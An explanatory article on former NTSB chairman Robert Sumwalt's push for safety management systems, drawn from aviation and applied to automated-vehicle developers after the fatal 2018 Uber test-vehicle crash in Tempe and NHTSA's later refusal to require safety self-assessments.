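# Robert Sumwalt's push for safety management systems among automated vehicle developers

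## Sumwalt, the NTSB and safety management systems in aviation

Robert L. Sumwalt, a former airline pilot, chaired the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, from 2017 to 2021. In November 2019, at the end of the board's investigation of a fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, Sumwalt urged every developer of automated vehicles to adopt a safety management system (SMS), a formal, organisation-wide way of finding, controlling and monitoring risk. He knew the method from aviation, where US airlines had been legally required to have an SMS since March 2018, and he had argued for such systems for more than a decade.

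### From the cockpit to the NTSB

Sumwalt was a pilot for 32 years and spent 24 of them at Piedmont Airlines and then US Airways, according to the NTSB. He retired from the airline in 2005 and managed the aviation department of SCANA, a Fortune 500 energy company, though the White House's *President Obama Announces Another Key Administration Post* (2011) gives 2004 as the start of that job. He became a member of the NTSB on 21 August 2006, with a two-year term as vice chairman. He was acting chairman from 31 March 2017 and took the oath as chairman on 10 August, according to Vertical's *Robert L. Sumwalt III becomes 14th NTSB chairman* (2017). Aviation Week's *Robert Sumwalt* dates his departure to 2021.

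The SCANA job shaped much of what he later told other managers. In *Can Bad Things Happen to Good Companies?* (2008), a speech to business aviation leaders, Sumwalt described a flight department with a habit of getting passengers where they needed to be, even though senior management wanted safety first. He tied the whole department's bonus to standard procedures and set a three-year goal of registration under IS-BAO, a voluntary industry standard built around an SMS. The department met the goal after he had left. He compared it with another company's flight department, which was equally well funded and had the same habit. He said perhaps the only difference was that the other department had a crash, which killed top executives and members of their families. He blamed a lack of safety leadership within the department.

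### Who has power over what

Congress has charged the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. The board determines a probable cause and issues safety recommendations, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them. Sumwalt (2019) told a Senate committee in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that the board does not write operating standards or certify organisations, people or equipment.

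In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the power to impose requirements. It approves aircraft designs, licenses pilots and must certify an airline before it can carry passengers. Road safety has no single equivalent regulator. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet those standards and do not need federal approval before selling a new model. The states license drivers and regulate how people use the roads.

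A test vehicle does not fit this split well. The hardware and software of its automated driving system (ADS) perform the whole driving task, while an employee sits behind the wheel to take over if the system fails. It is hard to settle whether this is a matter of vehicle safety or of driver conduct, and Sumwalt told the senators that it might not even be apparent who controls the vehicle. By his count, 29 states had some policy on ADS testing in late 2019 and 21 had none. Arizona, where the Uber vehicle crashed, was among the 29, but it had no safety-focused process for approving tests.

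### Safety culture

Safety culture is the shared values, attitudes and habits that shape how an organisation handles safety in practice. The term dates from the international inquiry into the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Sumwalt summarises it as doing the right thing even when no one is watching.

In *The Role of Organizational Culture, Safety Culture, and Safety Climate*, a paper from about 2012, Sumwalt wrote that culture takes a long time to form and cannot change quickly, while safety climate, which is what employees currently believe their managers care about, can shift fast. If managers call safety their highest priority but set it aside when production falls behind, workers notice and act accordingly. After a fatal subway collision in Washington in 2009, a supervisor told NTSB investigators that "the mentality now is move trains", although a trackside signal was not working properly.

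NTSB board members have disagreed about whether an organisation can cause an accident. After two aircraft collided on a runway in Atlanta in 1990, most members attributed the crash partly to the FAA's air traffic control procedures, which made too little allowance for human error. The chairman at the time dissented, arguing that people and equipment fail and that agencies do not cause accidents. Sumwalt sided with the majority because an inquiry that stops at the controller's mistake leaves in place the procedures that allowed the mistake to result in a collision.

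Senior managers can find it hard to judge their organisation's safety culture, however. The Washington subway's managers tracked occupational safety (slips, trips and falls, for instance), escalator injuries and crime in stations, none of which could reveal signalling faults. AIN's *Sumwalt Highlights Living Values, Safety Leaders* (2017) reported that NTSB surveys at Metro-North, a New York commuter railway that had five accidents in ten months, found that managers thought better of the safety culture than workers did. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB member pushes for safety culture* (2016), Sumwalt described executives' talk of safety as their top priority as "worn-out rhetoric". He said that priorities change, and he wanted safety to be a value instead.

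### The four parts of an SMS

An SMS turns those values into procedures. Sumwalt liked to compare it with financial management. Three weeks before the Tempe crash, he told Business Aviation Insider (2018) that a company that cares about money appoints a chief financial officer, sets controls and pays for audits, and that a company that cares about safety should manage it just as formally.

The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) gives the legal definitions for airlines. It defines a hazard as a condition that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an aircraft accident, and risk as the combination of the predicted severity and likelihood of a hazard's effect. A safety management system has four parts: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion.

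In *SMS*, a slide talk from 2012 or earlier, Sumwalt gave an example that shows how the parts fit together. A flight department uses an airport that has no precision approach (radio guidance that leads an aircraft to the runway in direction and height) and no working control tower at night.

A company has to have a safety policy in place before anyone raises a problem. Under the FAA rule, a single accountable executive who controls the money and the staff signs the policy. It commits resources, sets out how employees should report hazards and defines unacceptable behaviour. The company also has to name the managers who may accept a risk on its behalf. Sumwalt added a promise, signed by the chief executive, not to punish people for reporting honest mistakes.

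Suppose a pilot now reports the airport. In safety risk management, the department first describes the operation and what could go wrong, such as a crew flying a sound aircraft into the ground. It then scores the risk from 1 to 4, where 4 is worst, on a grid like the one in Sumwalt's slides. The grid has four grades of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and four of probability, from unlikely to likely. A negligible event scores at most 2, however often it happens, while a catastrophic one scores at least 2 and reaches 4 if it happens even occasionally.

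A crash of this kind would be catastrophic. If the department thinks it could happen at some time ("seldom"), the score is 3. Sumwalt's control was to stop using the airport at night, when the tower is closed, and when forecasters expect a cloud ceiling below 800 feet or visibility under two miles. The department then scores the risk again with the control in place. The slides first show a remaining score of 1, for an unlikely and negligible event, and then correct it to 2, for an unlikely and catastrophic one, because the restriction makes a crash less likely but doesn't reduce the harm to the people on board if one happens.

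For safety assurance, the department checks flight records, audits and confidential reports to see whether crews obey the restriction and whether it is strict enough. If pilots are still landing there on bad nights, the control has failed and the problem goes back to risk management. A flowchart in the FAA's *Safety Management System* joins the two processes in a continuous loop. Safety promotion covers training and communication, including explaining to crews why the restriction exists.

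Sumwalt also ranked controls from best to worst: designing out the hazard, guards, warnings, and procedures and training. By that ranking, the airport restriction belongs in the last group, and installing a precision approach would be better.

### How the SMS became law for airlines

On 14 October 2004, two Pinnacle Airlines pilots flying an empty regional jet climbed to 41,000 feet, its maximum operating altitude. They let the jet slow until it stalled, both engines failed, and the pilots died in the crash. The airline had training, manuals and check rides, but no effective way to stop crews from breaking the rules for fun when no passengers were aboard. Pilots may well behave differently on a check ride, when an examiner is in the cockpit.

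In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the FAA, the NTSB therefore asked the regulator to require an SMS at every airline (recommendation A-07-10). Sumwalt, five months into his time at the board, concurred. The board argued that airlines needed ways to monitor ordinary flights: routine analysis of flight recorder data, reports that pilots could file without fear of punishment, and confidential observations by people riding along. These tools existed, but few regional airlines used them. The board found only one regional carrier with an approved programme for analysing recorder data, apart from Pinnacle, which had adopted one after the crash.

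In July 2007 a Cessna belonging to NASCAR, the motor racing company, caught fire in flight and crashed in Florida, killing five people. The day before, a pilot had recorded a smell of burning electrical components and told a technician, but nobody inspected or grounded the aircraft. The NTSB also asked the FAA to encourage corporate flight departments to adopt an SMS, and separately asked it to require helicopter ambulance operators to have one.

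Other governments acted before the United States. Canada adopted an SMS rule for its airlines in 2005, and in 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air transport, told member states to require an SMS from January 2009. In 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to issue a rule by July 2012. The FAA published it in January 2015 and gave the 90 airlines it covered until March 2018 to comply. A later FAA rule, *Safety Management Systems*, extended the requirement to commuter, on-demand and commercial air tour operators.

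### Does an SMS prevent accidents?

The FAA justified the airline rule mainly with past accidents. Its analysts identified 123 airline accidents from fiscal years 2001 to 2010 with causes that an SMS could have mitigated, down from 172 in an earlier version of the analysis. These counts are judgements about what might have happened, based on the assumption that each airline would have spotted the hazard in time and acted on it. In its *Safety Management System Rule*, the agency rightly said only that such systems "may have prevented" many of the accidents.

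The FAA's economic estimate also assumes that airlines act on the problems they find. The FAA put the rule's benefits at between $205.0 million and $472.3 million over ten years and its costs at $224.3 million, not including the cost of fixing those problems. At the low end, the benefits are less than the costs even without counting any fixes.

Research that Sumwalt collected in his paper supports the related but different claim that organisations matter to safety. One team found 70 organisational causes in 60 aviation accidents. Boeing studied a dozen airlines with strong safety records and found firm management commitment at each, although studying only successful airlines cannot establish that commitment made them safe. Dov Zohar, who coined the term safety climate, concluded that it is a robust predictor of safety outcomes. His conclusion is a reason to survey employees, but it does not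 measure how accident rates change when a company adopts an SMS.

The accident record is also weak evidence of whether SMS works. In a second talk titled *SMS*, given to rail transit regulators around 2017, Sumwalt counted six billion passenger boardings on US airlines since the Colgan Air crash of February 2009. Those flights took place before the March 2018 deadline. Some airlines had built an SMS early, in an FAA pilot project, so SMS may deserve part of the credit, but the accident rate had also fallen substantially in the decade before the rule. Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large improvement would take many years to show up in the statistics.

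The evidence that an SMS can exist mostly on paper is firmer. After a Gulfstream business jet crashed on take-off in 2014, investigators found that its pilots had made the preflight check of the flight controls on only two of 175 flights, according to Business Aviation Insider (2022). Their flight department held the second stage of recognition under IS-BAO, the standard Sumwalt had pursued at SCANA. "You can fool the auditors, but you can never fool yourself," Sumwalt said of the case. He had been telling audiences to "forget SMS" for much the same reason, borrowing an FAA official's distinction between a safety management system, which a company has, and safety management, which it does.

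### An airline and a developer of unfinished software

An airline adds its SMS to an operation that other rules already constrain. The FAA has approved the aircraft, the pilots hold licences and face regular tests, and manuals prescribe what a normal flight looks like. Deviations such as a steep bank or a fast approach are therefore fairly easy to define. The FAA also has to accept the SMS itself.

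In 2019, a developer testing an ADS on public roads had much less to build on. Its software was unfinished and had what the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) called "expectations of failure". The danger to the public depended on the safeguards around that software. No federal standard defined adequate performance, and Sumwalt acknowledged to the senators that even a "vision test" for such a system would be difficult to devise.

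The pace of change also differs. Airlines must analyze the risks whenever they introduce or revise a system, such as a new aircraft type or procedure. The same duty would require a developer to analyze every software release that changes how the vehicle drives, and good results from the previous version would be only partial evidence about the next.

The objection that a company is too small for an SMS is weaker. The US Small Business Administration asked the FAA to exempt small airlines from most of the rule. The FAA refused because it held that the four parts only work together, but it let each airline scale them. A third of the airlines had ten or fewer aircraft, and at a small one the director of safety might be the only support staff. A start-up could manage an SMS on that scale. An SMS requires a company to decide such things as who may accept a risk and who is told about a near miss.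 These decisions do not depend on a mature product, and they arguably matter more where technical standards are missing.

The human's role is the hardest part to transfer from aviation. Airline crews have defined duties and rehearse failures in simulators. The person in a test vehicle mostly watches it drive acceptably, then has a second or two to notice when it stops doing so. People are poor at this kind of monitoring, as Sumwalt told the senators about drivers of partly automated cars. A developer whose main safeguard is an attentive employee relies on procedures and training, the controls that Sumwalt ranked last.

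## The Uber findings and Sumwalt's appeal to other developers, 2018 to 2019

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) developed and tested the company's automated vehicles. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of its test vehicles, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The automated driving system (ADS) was driving, and Uber ATG relied on a lone operator behind the wheel to monitor it.

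### The last six seconds

According to the NTSB's timeline, the vehicle's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the ADS classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the ADS switched its classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each switch, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily into the vehicle's path. Uber ATG had also not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

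The ADS detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Engineers had built in this delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and they expected the operator to take over in the meantime. After the delay, the ADS could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. In that situation, it was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually, not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

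The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber ATG had it switch off whenever the ADS was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations were Volvo's own and assumed ideal sensors, but a British laboratory that restaged the crash with a dummy also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed sharply.

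The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the vehicle was moving and looked back at the road about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering and prevent the crash.

### Who or what caused it

Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that the board voted 3–0 on the probable cause, which was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The board listed three contributing failures at Uber ATG, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated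 system less closely when it seldom fails. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The human-factors website Visual Expert called this ranking highly surprising, given that the board accepted that people monitor automation badly. The objection has some force, because the NTSB described the operator's behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of automation complacency, and the second description places some of the responsibility on the company that gave her the job. Still, playing a television show for the whole trip is different from losing concentration, and Uber ATG had forbidden it.

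Sumwalt voted for the finding, but he told the meeting that the failures of the operator and the automated driving system were "symptoms of a deeper problem", the company's safety culture, according to Claims Journal's *Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash Prompts Call for Tighter Oversight*. He had taken the same view of the Atlanta runway collision.

### Uber's failings, sorted by the four parts of an SMS

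The NTSB compared Uber ATG's practices with the four parts of an SMS and found deficiencies in each. On safety policy, the division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed safety. The company had a drug-testing policy but applied it sporadically. The Tempe operator had never taken a test, and nobody asked her to take one after the crash, though the policy required it.

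In safety risk management, Uber ATG removed backups from a system that it expected to make mistakes. It switched off Volvo's braking, and in the autumn of 2017 it stopped putting a second person in the vehicle. That person had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made recording simple enough for the driver to do, and the company could then run more vehicles.

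The division's safety assurance included cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Safety promotion was also weak. The ban on phones was one item in a policy booklet, and operators did not sign for it individually.

The removal of the second operator and the unwatched videos bear much more directly on Herzberg's death than the missed drug tests do. A police specialist examined the operator at the scene and found no reason to test her for drugs, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor. The missed tests are still evidence that Uber ATG did not enforce its own rules.

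### One hazard: a lone operator looks away

Uber ATG had some warning of this hazard. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who checked the videos caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The company retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

Under a proper safety policy, a named manager would have had to accept the risk of testing with one operator. Uber ATG called the change to one operator an operational decision. A policy would also have covered reporting. The company encouraged operators to report their own violations, but it made phone use at the wheel grounds for dismissal, so they had good reason to keep quiet. Sumwalt's promise not to punish honest mistakes might have encouraged operators to say that they were finding it hard to concentrate, though it would not have protected someone who watched television.

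The move to one operator changed how the company worked, so it would have called for safety risk management. The analysts would have had to describe how the hazard could lead to harm: the ADS misjudges a pedestrian, delays braking and depends on a person who is looking at a phone. A death counts as catastrophic on the grid in Sumwalt's slides. The probability is harder to rate, because looking away is deadly only if the ADS fails at the same moment. Uber ATG's vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and none of their 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian.

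An honest analyst could therefore have chosen "seldom" (a score of 3) or "unlikely" (a score of 2). Sumwalt's airport example also ended at 2, so a manager might have accepted that score and carried on, because the grid alone would not have required Uber ATG to act.

Uber ATG relied on a rule and on training, although better controls were available. Engineers could have let the ADS brake at once, kept Volvo's braking system on as a backup, or fitted an alarm to warn operators who looked away.

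The 18 violations would have mattered most for safety assurance. Managers usually checked videos only after someone had reported a possible violation, and they kept a record only if they found one. Nobody can calculate a violation rate from the 18 cases because the total number of checks is unknown. Random checks on a known number of trips would have provided a rate. The company dealt with each operator separately, whereas an assurance process would have tested whether the phone rule was working and, if not, sent the problem back to risk management.

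The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had won an award for her performance in late 2017. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash. On her first lap that night, she looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the section of road where the vehicle hit Herzberg on her second lap.

Safety promotion should also have spread knowledge within the company. Operators routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber ATG's trainers used motorised dummies to prepare them for this, but the software had no provision for a pedestrian who intended to cross there. A company that passed operators' experience on to its engineers would have had a better chance of noticing the gap.

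This example relies on hindsight to pick the hazard that turned out to matter from the many a test programme has to consider, and to assume that managers would have acted on what they learned. The NTSB also reports the 18 violations only as a total, so some may date from when vehicles still carried two people.

The hazard was foreseeable. Psychologists had known since at least the early 1980s that people get worse at spotting failures when failures are rare, and in 2015 the engineering body SAE published guidelines that covered the training and supervision of test operators. An SMS would have made the problem much harder to overlook, but whether it would have saved Herzberg depends on what Uber's managers would have done about it.

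### What Uber ATG had changed by November 2019

Uber ATG stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later. After an internal and an outside review, the company resumed road testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each vehicle.

Engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. They removed the one-second delay and let the ADS brake hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. The ADS now kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and took into account that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Uber ATG simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the ADS would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time.

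When the operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, made operators sign to acknowledge the phone policy and documented its drug tests. Any employee could now ask for vehicle testing to stop.

Uber ATG also set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, and it hired an aviation safety specialist to run operational safety. The outside reviewers had recommended an SMS, and in May 2019 the company told NTSB investigators that fully implementing one would take four to five years, until 2024. The NTSB judged that this plan and the new oversight of operators only began to address the deficiencies. By the time of the board meeting, Uber ATG was testing in far easier conditions than it had in Tempe.

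### "Are you?"

Sumwalt nevertheless held Uber up as an example to its competitors. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber's Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing*, he asked other developers at the meeting on 19 November 2019, "Uber is now working on a safety management system. Are you?" He told them they could start without having a crash first.

Sumwalt argued that every company testing unfinished software among the public shared Uber's problem and should study the crash. He also appealed to their self-interest, saying that the public will decide whether to accept automated vehicles and that one company's crash damages confidence in all of them. He praised Uber's cooperation and remarked that its chief executive had not hung up on him, a dig at Tesla's Elon Musk, who had abruptly ended a call during a dispute over a crash investigation.

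The next day Sumwalt told the Senate commerce committee that the NTSB remained concerned about the safety culture of the "numerous other ADS developers" running similar tests. The board had only indirect evidence for this, since Uber ATG was the only developer whose safety culture it had examined in the Tempe investigation. The board pointed to the safety self-assessment reports, in which developers describe how they handle the 12 safety elements in NHTSA's guidance. Filing a report was voluntary, and only 16 companies had done so by late 2019, while California alone had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator on board by that January.

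The two figures have different dates and cover different groups of companies, so 16 out of 62 is not a filing rate. Whether a company files a report also may not reflect how well it runs its tests. Electrek's *NTSB faults Uber for "Inadequate Safety Culture," also wants more from NHTSA* quotes the NTSB investigator Ensar Becic, who told the meeting that a few reports were detailed but that others "frankly read like marketing brochures". The figures do support the narrower point that neither regulators nor the public had a reliable way to tell careful developers from careless ones.

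Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, made the same comparison to a marketing brochure at the hearing where Sumwalt testified. She said more than 80 companies were testing on public roads and Uber was among those that had filed no report, but Uber had submitted one on 2 November 2018. On the same panel, Joel Szabat of the Department of Transportation said the department wanted to deal with safety concerns without hampering innovation.

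Sumwalt's prepared testimony to the senators mentions safety management systems only once, in a list of the expertise that Uber ATG had lacked. He did not ask the senators to make such systems compulsory.

### The six recommendations

The board's formal requests were narrower than Sumwalt's appeal. One went to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state and local officials and writes model programmes for them.

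| Number | Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Make everyone who tests, or intends to test, a developmental ADS on public roads submit a safety self-assessment report |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Set up a continuing evaluation of these reports and determine whether the plans contain appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of operators where there are any |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Make developers apply to test, with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators and with measures to prevent crashes or reduce their severity |
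| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit |
| H-19-51 | AAMVA | Tell the states about the Tempe crash and encourage them to adopt both of the measures requested of Arizona |
| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Finish putting in place an SMS for ADS testing that has at least the four standard parts |

Only Uber ATG received a formal request to adopt an SMS. The NTSB tracks and grades responses to its numbered recommendations, but Sumwalt made his appeal to other developers in a speech, which carried no such follow-up.

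The board had asked the FAA to make an SMS compulsory for airlines, but it did not ask NHTSA to do the same for developers. It asked instead for reports from developers and an evaluation of those reports. Many of NHTSA's 12 elements concern the vehicle itself, such as crashworthiness, cybersecurity and data recording, and a developer could write about all 12 without having an SMS. But an evaluator who checked for adequate monitoring of operators, as H-19-48 recommends, would probably have caught Uber ATG's main weakness.

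The requests also applied to testing rather than commercial service. The NTSB accepted that safety standards for a finished ADS would be complex to write, and no company was selling or operating one at the time. It considered a framework for testing achievable because NHTSA's guidance already provided the basis.

In H-19-48, the NTSB asked NHTSA to judge each plan but did not ask it to hold up testing until then, and H-19-47 covers companies already on the road. Some accounts made the request to NHTSA sound stronger. Claims Journal reported that the board wanted developers to stay off the road until regulators "sign off" on their safety documents. The European Transport Safety Council's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019) described a federal review process "before allowing" test vehicles on public roads.

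The NTSB contributed to the confusion by discussing "evaluation and approval" by NHTSA in the analysis before the two recommendations, but leaving approval out of the recommendations. Sumwalt mentioned only evaluation in the matching passage of his testimony.

The NTSB wanted states to sign off on testing by having experts review an application before an agency issued a permit. Pennsylvania already did something similar, although applying was voluntary. It had published guidance in July 2018, partly in response to the Tempe crash, and had asked all six applicants for more information before approving them. In Arizona, other developers could still test just as Uber ATG had. The NTSB acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether state rules of this kind make testing safer.

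### Sharper words for NHTSA

Sumwalt said after the meeting that the board had identified gaps that somebody needed to fill. His two colleagues were blunter. Jennifer Homendy read aloud NHTSA's mission statement, which begins with saving lives, and said that in her opinion the agency had "put technology advancement here before saving lives", Insurance Journal reported. She also criticized some states' testing policies, which she did not consider robust.

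Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman, filed a separate statement on 25 November. He agreed with the findings but refused to call the crash an accident because he thought everything about it was predictable except the exact time and place. He objected that NHTSA's guidance was only advisory, so safety depended on whether a company chose to follow it or a state chose to step in. He wanted immediate regulation, and he answered the concern that rules would soon be out of date by saying that regulators can change them as the technology develops.

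Sumwalt also told the senators that NHTSA's habit of waiting for defects to appear in partly automated cars, such as Teslas running Autopilot, was "misguided".

NHTSA said it would review the recommendations carefully, and correctly added that every vehicle on the road still needed a fully attentive operator at all times. Uber ATG had relied on the same requirement in Tempe. On 11 December Sumwalt signed the letters in which the NTSB (2019) formally issued its recommendations, including one to NHTSA's acting administrator, James Owens, who had sat beside him at the Senate hearing. Sumwalt asked for a reply within 90 days.

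## NHTSA's refusal to require safety reports, 2020 to mid-2021

James Owens, NHTSA's acting administrator, replied by letter on 6 March 2020, within the 90 days that Sumwalt had asked for. NHTSA (2020) declined to make developers submit safety self-assessment reports and put off any decision on evaluating them. The Eno Center for Transportation, a policy research group, notes that the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, only has to answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing. NHTSA was therefore free to decline. Federal agencies also have to weigh the costs and benefits of a safety regulation, which the NTSB does not have to do when it recommends one.

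### What a self-assessment contained

NHTSA set out the 12 safety elements in September 2017, in NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. Two of them concern the engineering process: system safety, which means designing out unreasonable risks, and validation methods. Four concern the driving itself:

- the operational design domain, meaning the conditions the company has designed the system for
- how the system detects and responds to objects and events
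- how it falls back to a safe state when something goes wrong
- the interface between the vehicle and people

The others are cybersecurity, crashworthiness, the system's behaviour after a crash, data recording, consumer education and training, and compliance with federal, state and local laws.

A company could say very little about any of these elements. NHTSA asked for concise information and suggested that companies state, for each element, either that they had considered it or that it did not apply. The reports were public, so companies were to leave out confidential information. NHTSA also presented the reports as a chance to "showcase their approach to safety", which may help explain why NTSB investigators thought some read like marketing brochures. Companies did not have to file a report or delay testing until they had filed one, and NHTSA did not approve the reports.

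In its Tempe report, the NTSB objected that the guidance said little about how to achieve the goals of each element and gave no way to judge whether a company's methods were adequate. For system safety, for example, NHTSA suggested that developers consider a hazard analysis and a risk assessment, which is close to the risk management part of an SMS. But a developer that switched off a car's own emergency brakes could write that it had considered system safety whether it had analyzed the risks carefully or not at all.

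In its first policy on automated vehicles, in 2016, NHTSA said that it might make the reports mandatory. In 2017 it replaced that policy with new guidance, which it strongly encouraged states not to write into law, although it suggested that states with an application process could ask companies for a safety and compliance plan.

### Owens's case for waiting

Owens mainly argued that developers did not agree on how to evaluate the information from a safety perspective. He wrote that NHTSA and the developers were still working towards objective and practicable measures, and that the voluntary approach was meanwhile "the best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. NHTSA would revisit the recommendations when there was more understanding and consensus. Owens said the agency shared the board's concerns about testing on public roads, and he asked the board to grade both responses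 as acceptable.

He was right that there was no agreed way to measure this. In 2017 NHTSA had described the 12 elements as the industry's consensus on what mattered, but acknowledged that there was no single standard for measuring how a company addressed them. The NTSB's own investigator, Ensar Becic, came close to conceding the point at the Automated Vehicle Symposium in 2020. According to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, he said his team kept asking how to judge a developer's safeguards without standards or assessment protocols.

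The lack of a standard for judging reports is a reason not to evaluate them, but it does not explain why NHTSA could not collect them from every developer. Owens's reason for that was speed. A voluntary programme does start faster than a federal rule, but this one had been running for two and a half years when he wrote. Becic told the symposium that only 23 of the 66 companies with permits to test in California, about a third, had submitted a self-assessment.

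Waiting for consensus also gave the companies that a rule would bind some influence over when it arrived.

### AV TEST

On 15 June 2020 NHTSA launched the Automated Vehicle Transparency and Engagement for Safe Testing (AV TEST) initiative. It planned a website where the public could see who was testing and where. Owens told Transport Topics for its article *Driverless Car Industry Gets a Nudge on Standards, Transparency* that some testing had "fallen short of the safety standards that we all expect". Participation was voluntary, and nine companies and eight states initially signed up.

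A participating company had to enter the location of its tests, the type of road and vehicle, the status and purpose of the operation, and whether the vehicle carried a safety operator. It could add a link to its self-assessment if it had one. The day before the Tempe crash, Uber ATG could have filled in every required field accurately without describing how it supervised the operators in its vehicles.

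In comments to NHTSA on 21 August 2020, the NTSB objected that companies' submissions were voluntary and that NHTSA did not require specific information about testing. The Center for Auto Safety (2020), a consumer group, also opposed voluntary submission and wanted NHTSA to make it mandatory.

NHTSA replied that compulsory reporting and safety evaluation were "outside of the scope of the project", which was to give the public a central database of high-level information. It required few fields to avoid excluding companies, and General Motors had warned that developers keep very different kinds of data. NHTSA also admitted that entries could become outdated because nobody had to update them.

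This was a fair description of AV TEST, but NHTSA had chosen the scope itself. It gave the same answer in 2023 to an association of truck drivers, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA rejects call to make AV test reporting mandatory*. The association pointed out that NHTSA had by then ordered companies to report crashes, so it clearly could demand safety information. The AV TEST database had 38 non-state participants at that point, close to the 40 that NHTSA had predicted. It showed reasonably well who was testing where, but it did not include the evaluation that the board wanted.

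### The NTSB's reply

In December 2020 NHTSA asked for comments on a possible federal safety framework for automated driving systems. It listed mandatory reporting among the regulatory tools it might use, so it had not permanently ruled out the idea.

The NTSB (2021) responded on 1 February 2021 in a letter signed by Sumwalt. He repeated the board's criticism, first made in December 2018, that NHTSA's general, voluntary guidance showed "a willingness to let manufacturers and operational entities define safety". He described evaluating the reports as a way to set an achievable minimum level of safety for testing, which states could use when deciding whether to let a company test.

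The board had refused Owens the rating he asked for and classified both of its requests to NHTSA as "Open—Unacceptable Response", according to the list of recommendations attached to the letter. It had found Uber ATG's response acceptable so far, had closed its request to the motor vehicle administrators' association as acceptably completed, and was still waiting to hear from Arizona.

An official could make the kind of minimum check Sumwalt described without an agreed measure of how well the software drives. The official could ask whether anyone reviews the videos of operators, how many trips they sample, what happens if an operator looks away, and whether the car's original emergency brakes still work. Uber ATG's arrangements before the crash would have done badly on all four. This is the best answer to Owens, because in H-19-48 the NTSB asked NHTSA to look for appropriate safeguards in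 a test plan, not to certify the driving system.

The NTSB did not say how much monitoring is enough, though. An evaluator would have to decide, for example, whether one operator with an alarm that detects inattention is as safe as two operators without one, and a company could reasonably ask for the basis of that decision. A minimum check would work much better for finding missing safeguards than for judging mediocre ones.

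Making NHTSA's self-assessments compulsory would probably also have missed a large test programme run by Tesla. The company had recently released a test version of its Autopilot software, described as having full self-driving capability, to drivers on public roads. The NTSB regarded this as testing highly automated technology with limited oversight. But Tesla classed the software as Level 2, meaning that a driver must supervise it at all times, and the self-assessments cover only Levels 3 to 5.

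### The shuttle in Las Vegas

NHTSA's December notice described developers as doing rigorous engineering and safety analysis before testing on public roads. Sumwalt called this description "probably unrealistic" in his letter, citing Uber ATG and an automated shuttle that had a minor crash in Las Vegas on its first day of operation.

The shuttle had no steering wheel or other traditional controls. Its operator, Keolis North America, told NHTSA that a trained attendant would be on board whenever it ran, able to take control if necessary. Keolis also reported that the vehicle was fully equipped for manual operation. After the crash, the NTSB found that the attendant had been paying attention but could not easily reach the manual controller, which limited his ability to take over.

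Crashes involving two companies are not enough evidence to judge how carefully the rest of the industry prepared. The Las Vegas case is still awkward for NHTSA, because the agency had received a specific assurance about a safeguard that did not work as described.

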